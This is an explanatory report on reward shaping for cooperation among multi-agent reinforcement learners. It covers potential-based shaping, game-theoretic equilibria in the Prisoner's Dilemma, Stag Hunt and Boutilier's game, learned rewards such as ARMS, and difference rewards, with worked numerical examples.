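# Reward shaping for cooperation among learning agents

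## What does it mean to point learning agents at a joint goal through their rewards?

Reward shaping is a machine learning technique in which a designer adds a term to a learning agent's reward to change what the agent learns or how quickly it learns. Researchers first used it on single agents, but designers can also use it to steer a group of agents that share an environment. Each agent still pursues its own reward, and the designer sets those rewards so that the agents' separate pursuits lead to a good joint outcome. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from rewards, and on game theory, which studies situations where one agent's best choice depends on what others choose.

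### One learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. At each step, the agent is in some state (for example, its position and battery charge), takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. It picks actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each available action in each state.

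The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by sets of states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

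The agent's aim is a high discounted return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if an agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

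Q-learning is a well-known method for estimating those values. The agent starts with guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · (highest Q-value in the new state) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which scales the correction. Suppose the old guess is 4, the reward is 1, the best guess in the new state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket comes to 5.5, and the guess moves from 4 to 4.15. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads back through the states that lead to it, which takes a long time if the agent seldom reaches the reward. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return.

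Q-learning converges on the best policy's Q-values if there are finitely many states and actions and the learning rate is suitable. This guarantee assumes that the environment's rules do not change.

### Several learners

A Markov game extends the model to a group. Each agent has its own set of actions, their joint action changes the state, and each agent then receives its own payoff. In this report, an agent's payoff is what the game or the world gives it, measured the same way regardless of the agent's goals.

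Each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also learning. An action that earned a high reward with a clumsy partner may earn a low one with a practised partner, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. Du and colleagues call this non-stationarity. A designer could avoid it by treating the whole group as one learner, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. Many researchers therefore let each agent learn independently, as if the others were fixed, and accept that the guarantee for a single learner no longer applies.

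Game theory offers some guidance on where independent learners can settle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. In a two-agent game, the pair of actions (a, b) is an equilibrium if no other action earns the first agent more against b, and no other action earns the second agent more against a. If independent learners settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, as Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent, because the definition only rules out gains from one agent deviating alone.

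How much trouble this causes depends on how the payoffs relate to one another. In a game with one common payoff, all agents receive the same number, and the best joint policy is automatically an equilibrium because nobody could gain by leaving it. The difficulty there is credit assignment. One number reports on everyone's behaviour at once, so an agent that did nothing useful receives the same encouragement as the agent that did the work. In a mixed-motive game each agent has its own payoff, and the interests partly agree and partly clash. Individual payoffs are easier to learn from, Du and colleagues write, but such games contain many poor equilibria. (In a strictly competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, two players have nothing to cooperate about.)

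### Two small games

Much of the argument about shaping relies on two games, each small enough to fit in a table. Both have a single state and two players, who choose at the same time. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. These payoffs are the ones in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
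|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which earns each of them 3 instead of 1. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn them an average of only 2.5 a round. This is the purest case of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so.

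The result applies to a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, with no fixed last round, and can remember what happened, a strategy of cooperating until the first betrayal and then defecting forever can sustain cooperation. John Nash pointed this out in comments on an early draft about the game. Learners whose policies ignore past rounds cannot use such threats, and much of the work on shaping concerns learners of that kind.

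The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two people can hunt a stag together or each can forage alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer set the payoff for hunting together at 2 and for foraging at 1, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. With that last number at −2 the table is:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Here no agent gains by abandoning the hunt while its partner hunts, so joint hunting is an equilibrium. Joint foraging is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to hunting alone falls from 1 to −2. Both agents prefer joint hunting but may still fail to reach it. An agent that believes its partner will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, from hunting, and is certain to get 1 from foraging. Hunting has the higher expected reward only if p is above three quarters.

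Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simple model to show how this affects learning. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, makes the best reply to that belief, and then shifts the belief towards what it saw the partner do. If both beliefs start above the threshold of three quarters, both agents hunt, which strengthens their beliefs, and they keep hunting. If both start below it, the agents keep foraging. If the beliefs start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The set of starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium is called that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If each starting belief is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both lie above the threshold in one case out of sixteen and both lie below it in nine, so hunting, the better equilibrium, has the smaller basin.

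### Payoff, internal reward, shaping term, team objective

The number an agent's learning algorithm increases need not be the agent's payoff. It is the internal reward, and the designer can build it freely. Whatever the designer adds to the payoff is the shaping term:

internal reward = payoff + shaping term

The team objective is something else again, the measure of joint success by which the designer judges the group. Often it is the sum of the payoffs, but it does not have to be. (Many papers call the payoff "extrinsic" or "environment" reward and the internal reward "intrinsic". How firm the line between inner and outer reward is remains in dispute.)

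Suppose two robots tend an orchard. Fruit ripens only while the irrigation channel is clear of weeds, and each robot's payoff is the number of fruit in its own basket. Pulling weeds doesn't add to that payoff, so robots that learn from payoff alone tend to pick fruit and leave the weeding to each other until the trees dry out. The designer adds 0.2 to a robot's reward for each clump of weeds it pulls, and judges the pair by the total number of fruit they collect.

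On a good day, robot A pulls 30 clumps and picks 4 fruit, while robot B pulls none and picks 20. A's payoff is 4 and its shaping term is 6, so its internal reward is 10. The team objective is 24. Then A learns to stay in the channel all day and pulls 60 clumps, although 30 were enough to keep the water running. Its internal reward rises to 12, but its payoff drops to 0 and, with B still picking 20, the team objective drops to 20. The learning algorithm is working correctly, because it optimizes only A's internal reward.

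### How "shaping" came to mean added reward

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), dates the practice to a day in 1943 when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, taught a pigeon to bowl. A pigeon does not swat a wooden ball down a miniature alley on its own, so a trainer who waits for the complete behavior has nothing to reward. Skinner rewarded whatever came closest to that behavior, then required a little more. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives the usual definition of shaping as "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response".

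Skinner first used the word in print in 1951, in an article for *Scientific American* on how to teach animals. One of his examples was a dog that learns to hold its head high. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the far wall and gives food whenever the dog's head happens to rise above it. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a higher line, and food now follows only when the head clears the new one. According to Peterson, Skinner had probably never done this with a dog when he wrote it. *Look* magazine called his bluff and brought him a young Dalmatian, Agnes, with the request that she run up a wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall, rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes, and had her doing it within twenty minutes. (Peterson adds that Dalmatians are great jumpers.)

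Machine learning borrowed the word "shaping" and uses it more loosely. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, describe two of its uses. One, which is fairly close to Skinner's, is making a task gradually harder so that the agent can apply what it learned on an easy version to the next. The other, now the usual sense of "reward shaping", is keeping the task the same and adding intermediate rewards that mark progress. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly compares this to animal training. A trainer who feeds an animal for approaching a lever does not have to wait for it to press the lever by accident, and a programmer can do the same for an agent by adding artificial rewards to the task's own.

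Skinner's trainer stops rewarding earlier approximations, so the animal cannot keep earning rewards by repeating them. But a shaping term normally stays in the internal reward for as long as the agent learns, and an agent may find that collecting it yields more reward than doing the task. Konidaris and Barto mention as a known drawback of the method that added rewards "may alter the optimal solution, leading to unexpected behavior".

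### Three things a designer may want

A designer may want to speed up learning, steer agents to a better equilibrium that the game already has, or create a good equilibrium in a game that has none. Papers call all three "shaping", but the three goals require different methods.

Reward shaping was originally meant to speed up learning. Laud describes the problem as the delay between taking an action and finding out what it was worth, and argues that good shaping rewards shorten that delay. Konidaris and Barto tested a version in which the agent works out its own shaping rewards. The agent had to steer a rod past obstacles until the tip touched a target, in a square world with beacons whose signals faded with distance. It practised in small worlds, learned which signals went with high value, and used that as guidance in a 40-by-40 world it had not seen. Practising in just one world reduced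 the number of steps it needed to first find the target by a statistically significant amount, and the guidance did not stop later learning from converging. When the aim is speed, the ideal shaping term helps the agent reach the best policy sooner without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, for a single learner, shaping terms built from a potential function, which gives each state a score, do not change which policy is best.

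Faster learning is of little use in the Stag Hunt if the agents are learning to forage together, so the designer wants to change which equilibrium they reach. Suppose every act of hunting, alone or together, earns a shaping term of 1. Joint hunting now gives an internal reward of 3 and lone hunting −1, and an agent does better by hunting if it believes the chance that its partner will hunt is above one half, rather than three quarters. Both equilibria remain, but the agents' starting beliefs now both favour hunting in four cases out of sixteen, up from one, and both favour foraging in four, down from nine. Once both agents are hunting, neither has to give up any payoff to continue, so the designer could then remove the shaping term without giving either a reason to stop.

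Shaping cannot steer agents to a better equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game has none. A shaping term that preserved the game's equilibria would leave mutual defection as the only one, however fast the agents learned. To get cooperation, the designer has to change the game the agents are in effect playing, whose payoffs are their internal rewards. One way is a prosocial weight, which makes part of an agent's internal reward come from the other agents' payoffs. Another is a plain bonus for cooperating. If the bonus is below 1, defection remains the better choice whatever the other agent does. Between 1 and 2, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so in the stable outcomes one agent cooperates and the other defects. Only above 2 is cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

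The bonus still leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. With a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating, two shaped agents cooperate and receive payoffs of 3 each, but either could get 5 by defecting while the other cooperates, so the incentive to defect returns if the designer removes the bonus. The outcome also depends on which other agents are learning. A shaped agent that cooperates with an unshaped defector receives a payoff of 0 in every round, but its internal reward is 2.5, compared with 1 for defecting, so its learning algorithm continues to favor cooperation.

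## Can extra reward help agents coordinate without changing the game?

A bonus for cooperating changes the game that the agents are in effect playing. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding reward that leaves the game alone. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and whenever an agent moves from state s to state s′ its internal reward includes the shaping term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

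where γ is the agent's own discount factor. An agent that moves towards high-potential states collects reward on the way and loses it again if it turns back. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the form to reinforcement learning in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, along with ways of building a potential from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the mathematics further back, to a similar result that Porteus published in 1975.

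### Why the added terms cancel

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and finishes in s₃. Its return discounts the second shaping term by γ and the third by γ², so the three terms are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of final states to 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The middle terms of a longer path cancel in the same way. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit.

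The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the shaping adds the same amount to its return whatever it does. One result is that an agent cannot gain extra reward from the shaping by cycling through the same states, as Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

In the orchard example, a plain bonus of 0.2 for each clump of weeds pulled kept robot A in the irrigation channel all day. Suppose the designer instead gives the channel a potential of −0.2 for each clump growing in it, with no discounting within the day, and sets the potential to 0 at the end of the day. Pulling a clump still adds 0.2 to the robot's reward at once, but a clump that grows back subtracts 0.2. If the day starts with 10 clumps, the shaping terms add up to 2 whether the robot pulls every clump or none, so they give robot A no reason to weed all day. But its only reason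 to weed is then the fruit it collects for itself, so if leaving the weeds to robot B was its best choice without any bonus, it still is.

### Why every equilibrium survives

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a Markov game, however many of the agents the designer shapes. Their proof takes one agent at a time and compares its policies while holding all the others' policies fixed. Shaping lowers the return of each of that agent's policies by the same Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. The differences between their returns also stay the same, so a policy that falls slightly short of the best reply still falls short by the same amount.

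*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives a different proof of the same result, in which each agent can have its own potential function. It also proves a converse, that any shaping term without the potential-based form may change the equilibrium of some game.

Lu and colleagues construct such a game in their proof. One agent can go from a start state to an end state either directly or by a detour through a third state, and the other agents' actions have no effect. If the shaping term came from a potential, it would add the same discounted total on both routes. Suppose instead that it adds 2 more on the detour. Lu and colleagues then set the payoff for the direct route to half that difference, which is 1, and the payoff for the detour to 0. An agent that learns from payoff alone takes the direct route, but a shaped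 agent takes the detour because the extra 2 outweighs the lost 1.

The converse still allows other kinds of bonus to be harmless in some games. The bonus of 1 for hunting in the Stag Hunt was not potential-based, yet joint hunting and joint foraging both remained equilibria. It did move a third equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random, by lowering each agent's probability of hunting from three quarters to one half. A potential-based bonus is guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged, even if the designer doesn't know the game's payoffs or how it moves from state to state.

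### The same thing as a different first guess

For a Q-learning agent, potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as different starting Q-values. Wiewiora proved this by comparing two learners. One receives its payoff plus the shaping term and starts with its Q-values at, say, 0. The other receives only its payoff but starts with every Q-value in state s at Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 5 in the current state and 10 in the next, γ is 0.9, and the move brings no payoff. The shaped learner receives a shaping term of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Its Q-values are 0, so its error is 4. The other learner's Q-value is 5, and the discounted value of its next state is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its error is also 4. Both learners therefore correct their Q-values by the same amount. If they go through the same experiences, their corrections also match at every later step, so their Q-values in any state s always differ by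 Φ(s) for every action.

Most learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. An ε-greedy agent, for example, usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and otherwise takes a random one. Adding the same number to every action's Q-value doesn't change the comparison, so the two learners behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several Q-learners in one environment by including all the agents' actions and rewards in the record of experience.

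Wiewiora concluded that when the states fit in a table, a programmer can set the starting values instead of using the shaping term. In larger tasks, a neural network often estimates the values. Its starting values are difficult to set state by state, so the shaping term is still useful there.

The equivalence also explains why the same advice can work well or badly depending on its scale. When an agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make its search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the initial Q-values and on the payoffs, and that a simple linear shift of the potential can increase it. For example, the designer might add 10 to the potential of every state except the final ones, which keeps the non-final states in the same order. If γ is 0.9, the shaping term then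 drops by 1 on each move before the last, so actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores more.

### Boutilier's coordination game

Potential-based shaping can change where a group of learners ends up if starting Q-values can, even though shaping doesn't change the equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game based on one by Boutilier. Two agents each choose action a or b. On the first move, only agent 1's choice matters. If it picks b, the agents take a safe branch and receive 9. If it picks a, both choose again, and they receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't.

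Devlin and Kudenko list three equilibria: matching on a, matching on b, and taking the safe branch. The safe branch is an equilibrium only if agent 2 is a little unpredictable at the fork, as an agent that still explores is. If agent 1 knew what agent 2 would do there, it could go to the fork, match that action and earn 10. If agent 2 instead picks its likelier action with probability m, going to the fork and playing that action earns agent 1 an average of 20m − 10, which exceeds the safe branch's 9 only if m is above 0.95.

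All the agents were ε-greedy Q-learners with a discount factor of 1. Some learned from payoff alone. Others received shaping from a good potential, which assigned 5 to the start, 10 to the fork, 15 to the matching outcome and 0 to everything else. The rest received shaping from a bad potential, which assigned the 15 to the mismatch instead.

With the good potential, moving from the start to the fork adds 10 − 5 = 5. Matching there adds another 15 − 10 = 5, and the final move, from the matching state to a potential of 0, subtracts 15, for a total of −5. The terms on the mismatch path are 5, −10 and 0, which also total −5. On the safe branch, the first move subtracts 5 and the rest add nothing, so the total is again −5. Devlin and Kudenko do not specify the shaping on the last move, so these sums follow Lu and colleagues' rule that a final state has a potential of 0. The bad potential changes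 only the order in which the agents gain and lose. Matching brings 5, −10 and 0, and mismatching brings 5, 5 and −15.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried plain bonuses, which an agent received for entering a state and never had to give back: 5 for the start, 10 for the fork and 30 for the mismatch. The table shows the total value of each path.

| Path | Payoff alone | Good potential | Bad potential | Plain bonuses |
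|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, then match | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Safe branch | 9 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Fork, then mismatch | −10 | −15 | −15 | 35 |

Either potential lowers every path's total reward by 5, so their order stays the same. The plain bonuses give the worst path the highest total reward, 5 + 10 + 30 − 10 = 35.

Devlin and Kudenko ran each experiment 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching 72% of the time. With the good potential they did so 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. With the bad potential they settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents needed 29,000 to settle. They never settled on matching, or on mismatching, even though the designer had given mismatching the highest potential.

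The starting Q-values may explain this. Under the bad potential, the agents begin as if a mismatch were worth 15 and a match nothing, so at first an action loses value after a match and gains value after a mismatch. The agents eventually learn that a mismatch carries a penalty of 10, but by then agent 1 has probably seen mostly bad results at the fork and turned to the safe branch. Once an agent stops going to the fork, it rarely finds out that matching would be rewarded.

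The agents with plain bonuses learned to mismatch. Their bonuses had created a new equilibrium, in which each agent receives a payoff of −10 and neither can raise its internal reward by changing its own actions. Devlin and Kudenko changed the size of the number as well as its form, from a potential of 15 to a plain bonus of 30. With a plain bonus of 20 or less for the mismatch, matching would still have been rewarded at least as well. A potential of any size cancels out of the totals, so even a potential of 300 on the mismatch would not have changed them, though it might have misled the agents for longer.

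For a single Q-learner, the choice of potential affects only how long learning takes, because with enough exploration the agent reaches the best policy from any starting guess. Among several learners, each agent's early actions affect what the others learn. A potential can therefore change which of the game's equilibria the group reaches, for better or worse, but it cannot add new ones.

### Why it fails in one Prisoner's Dilemma and works in many

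A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma ends after one decision, so potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from every payoff. With a potential of 2 at the start, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 instead of 3, and mutual defection gives −1 instead of 1. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −2. Defecting is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

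Treating "both cooperated" as a separate state with a high potential doesn't get around this, because that state is final. If its potential is 0, the shaping changes nothing, and if its potential is higher, the agents in effect receive a plain bonus for cooperating.

In the repeated game, agents that remember earlier rounds can sustain cooperation. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had agents play repeatedly and remember only the last round. The state consisted of each player's previous move, so there were four states. The payoffs were the usual ones, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5.

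Babes and colleagues checked all sixteen deterministic strategies with one round of memory for those that were the best reply to a copy of themselves after every possible history, including histories that don't normally occur. Game theorists call a pair of such strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium. Three strategies qualified: always defecting, cooperating until someone defects, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and otherwise defects. Pavlov earned by far the most.

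Pavlov is stable here because defecting once lowers a player's return. With γ at 0.9, two Pavlov players who cooperate forever each have a return of 30. If one defects once, it gets 4 in that round. Both defect in the next round, which adds 0.9 × 1, and then they cooperate again, which adds 0.81 × 30. The total is 29.2, less than the 30 from cooperating throughout. If the temptation were 5, the total would be 30.2 and defecting would be better. Babes and colleagues note that this version of the game needs two rounds of memory.

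They set each state's potential to its value when both players follow Pavlov. Ignoring random exploration, this is 30 after a round in which the players did the same thing and 28 after any other. They used these values as starting Q-values, which by Wiewiora's result is the same as shaping. After both players cooperate, an agent therefore starts with an estimate of 30 for either action. If both cooperate again, it receives 3 and a next state worth 0.9 × 30, or 30 in total, so its estimate for cooperating doesn't change. If it defects while its partner cooperates, it receives 4 and a next state worth 0.9 × 28, or 29.2 in total, so its estimate for defecting falls.

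Shaping improved the agent's bad runs but did little for a typical one. The shaped agent played an ordinary Q-learner for 40,000 rounds in each of 1,000 runs, and the scores are averages over the last 5,000 rounds. Its median score was 2.79 a round, compared with 2.78 for an ordinary Q-learner in its place. At the lower quartile it scored 2.25 compared with 1.51, but at the upper quartile it did slightly worse, with 2.81 compared with 2.92. These scores support a narrower claim than the consistent convergence to cooperation that Babes and colleagues describe. The effect of shaping also depended on the learning rates, because the shaped agent adapts to its opponent instead of leading it if the opponent learns too slowly.

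Against an opponent that cooperated unconditionally, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned 3.96 a round, the same as an unshaped learner. Its potential made it start out as if cooperation would last, but it stopped cooperating when defecting earned more. A large enough plain bonus for cooperating, or enough weight on its partner's payoff, would have kept it cooperating.

### What the guarantee requires

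The terms cancel only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose a programmer leaves γ out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts at 0.9. Entering a state with a potential of 10 then adds 10, but leaving it one step later takes away only 9 after discounting. The agent gains 1 from the visit and has a reason to seek out high-potential states and stay there.

Final states need a potential of 0 because otherwise the agent keeps whatever potential it ends on. Suppose the shaping in Boutilier's game stopped before the last move, and the mismatch had a potential of 40. Mismatching would be worth −10 − 5 + 40 = 25, while matching would be worth 10 − 5 = 5.

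The potential may change during learning, as long as the amount the agent loses on leaving a state is based on the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the terms still cancel under this condition. However, the shaping is no longer equivalent to setting starting Q-values, since a starting value can't include later changes.

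They tested this by making the potential as uninformative as they could. One agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, and each state it entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. The agent took longer to learn than one without shaping, but it found the shortest route even though the potential never converged. Laud had argued that the potential must converge before the agent can.

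Devlin and Kudenko then put agents with random potentials into Boutilier's game, this time with a safe payoff of 5. Unshaped agents learned to match less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned to match more often, even when the potentials were biased towards the mismatch, and none of them settled on mismatching. The result confirms the theory about equilibria but makes it harder to say why shaping helps in any given experiment. Here the potentials contained no useful advice, so any benefit came from the different exploration they caused. To show that a potential's content is useful, an experimenter should compare that potential with a random one.

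A potential might score actions as well as states. In their earlier paper, Devlin and Kudenko expected a suitable version to preserve the equilibria too. As support, they cited their experiments with Grześ in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football drill in which one side tries to keep the ball.

### Potentials from a vision model

The theory doesn't explain how to find a good potential. Lu and colleagues note that a natural choice is the value of each state in equilibrium, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the game. Recent work uses other models to find a potential.

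In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven simulated footballers who received a reward only when they scored. Their system draws the state of the match as a picture and gives it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a sentence, such as "The ball is close to the opponent's goal". The closeness of the fit is the potential. Every 50 training epochs, a larger vision model uses a replay of the last match and the training record to pick the next sentence from a prepared list.

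On the harder of two full-field tasks, the team won more often than teams trained with three standard algorithms. It also beat a team whose potential came from World Cup data on how likely each area of the field is to lead to a goal. Ma and colleagues saw that, without shaping, one player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or crowded into a corner. The shaped team kept its formation and passed the ball.

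Ma and colleagues prove the standard guarantee that the equilibria stay the same for a given sentence, using the agents' own discount factor and a final potential of 0. Their proof does not cover changing from one sentence to the next, but the 2012 result does if each state has the same potential when an agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. The easiest way to ensure this is to change sentences only between matches.

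The experiments also fit the idea that shaping affects where learning ends up. Multiplying a potential by a constant gives another potential, so the weight on the shaping term does not affect the equilibria. Yet the win rate was highest at a weight of 0.5 and lower at both 0.1 and 1. When the researchers used a single sentence throughout, it clearly changed how the team played. A sentence about attacking, for example, produced more shots. The sentence cannot have made attacking more valuable than winning, so each sentence probably guided the team to a different way of playing, among many, where learning then stopped.

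### A learned reward in place of the payoff

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) drops potentials. A neural network produces an agent's entire internal reward, and the agent learns from that instead of its payoff. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the agents learn from the network's current reward. In the other, the system takes pairs of short stretches of recorded play and adjusts the network so that its reward ranks each pair in the same order as their payoffs.

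Abboud and Gal prove that if the learned reward ranks every possible course of play exactly as the payoff does, each agent's best replies stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, because the theorem assumes an exact ranking and training only approximates one. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, and it works only if the other agents' policies are deterministic too.

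In Boutilier's game, the payoffs are −10, 9 and 10. Replacing the 9 with 0 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but it can change agent 1's best reply when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose agent 2 plays a at the fork nine times out of ten. If agent 1 goes to the fork and plays a, it earns an average of 8 under either reward. That is less than the safe payoff of 9 but more than the safe reward of 0, so agent 1's best reply changes from the safe option to the fork. A potential-based term would have shifted all three numbers by the same amount and left the best reply unchanged.

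In the experiments, agents had to reach one destination after another on a crowded grid without blocking each other. An agent earned a small payoff for each waypoint along its route, but received the accumulated amount only every 20 steps. In training with 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms tested, ARMS agents collected a total original payoff of 2,156, compared with 1,307 for agents with a potential based on distance and 1,213 for unshaped agents. ARMS agents also collided less on 50 new maps. ARMS had no advantage when agents received the payoff at every step.

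However, the 16 agents that scored 2,156 together reached only about one destination in every two episodes of 256 steps. They had learned to move back and forth, picking up waypoint payoffs half the time. After Abboud and Gal increased exploration, the group reached about eight destinations per episode. The waypoint payoff itself rewarded this back-and-forth movement, so a learned reward that reproduced the payoff's ranking perfectly would have kept the problem.

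## If the team's goal is known, why not simply reward every agent for it?

In the orchard example, each robot's payoff was the fruit in its own basket, but the designer judged the pair by the total. An obvious fix is to use that total, the team objective, as both robots' internal reward. A robot then has a reason to pull weeds even if its partner picks all the extra fruit. It also has a reason to stop once the channel is clear, because more weeding adds no fruit.

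In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) call a set of rewards "factored" if an agent that raises its own reward, while the others behave as before, always raises the team objective too. A shared reward is factored by definition, but it is hard for agents to learn from.

### Why agents learn slowly from a shared reward

Suppose a robot is comparing two ways of spending its day, one of which adds one more fruit a day to the team's total than the other. The robot sees only the total, which also depends on every other robot's harvest. If each of those harvests varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 fruit, the noise they add has a standard deviation of 3 with one partner and 30 with 100 partners. To average that noise down to half a fruit, the robot has to try each option for 36 days with one partner and for 3,600 days with 100.

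*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) derives similar growth for policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual. With a shared reward, that comparison mixes the agent's own effect with the other agents' effects, which are noise for its learning. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the variance of the learning signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This fits the orchard, where the harvests vary independently. If the other agents' results rise and fall together, the variance can grow with the square of their number.

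An agent may also learn to do nothing, since it receives the same reward as the teammates that do the work. Du and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. They add that learners have trouble telling a teammate's experiments apart from random events in the environment, so an agent may give up a good action because a teammate tried a bad one at the same moment.

### Subtracting what the others did

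Wolpert and Tumer proposed removing from each agent's reward the part of the team objective that the agent had nothing to do with. Write G(a) for the team objective when the agents take the joint action a. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a without agent i)

The second term is the team objective for the same joint action, but with agent i's action removed or replaced by a fixed default, such as staying at home. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

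Suppose agent i switches to another action while the others keep theirs. The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so the difference reward Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as the team objective G. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives the same guarantee for any choice of default. The agent's best replies are therefore the same as under the shared reward, much as they are under potential-based shaping.

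The subtraction removes noise because anything agent i doesn't affect appears in both terms and cancels. If the orchard's total is the sum of the baskets and no robot affects another's harvest, the other robots' harvests cancel and each robot's difference reward is its own harvest. If one robot's weeding lets another pick more, the weeder's difference reward includes the extra fruit.

For example, three robots might have to inspect different sites, with the number of sites covered as the team objective. Robots 1 and 2 are at site A and robot 3 is at site B, so each robot receives a shared reward of 2. Without robot 1, the team would still cover two sites, so robot 1's difference reward is 2 − 2 = 0, and the same is true for robot 2. Without robot 3, the team would cover only one site, so robot 3's difference reward is 2 − 1 = 1.

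| Sites of robots 1, 2 and 3 | Shared reward | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C, C, B | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

When robot 1 moves to site C, the team objective and robot 1's difference reward both rise by 1. Robot 2's difference reward also rises from 0 to 1, although it has not moved, because it is now the only robot at A. So a difference reward can still depend on what the others do. If robots 1 and 2 leave A for C at the same time, neither gains, even though either move alone would have helped. The guarantee covers only one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs.

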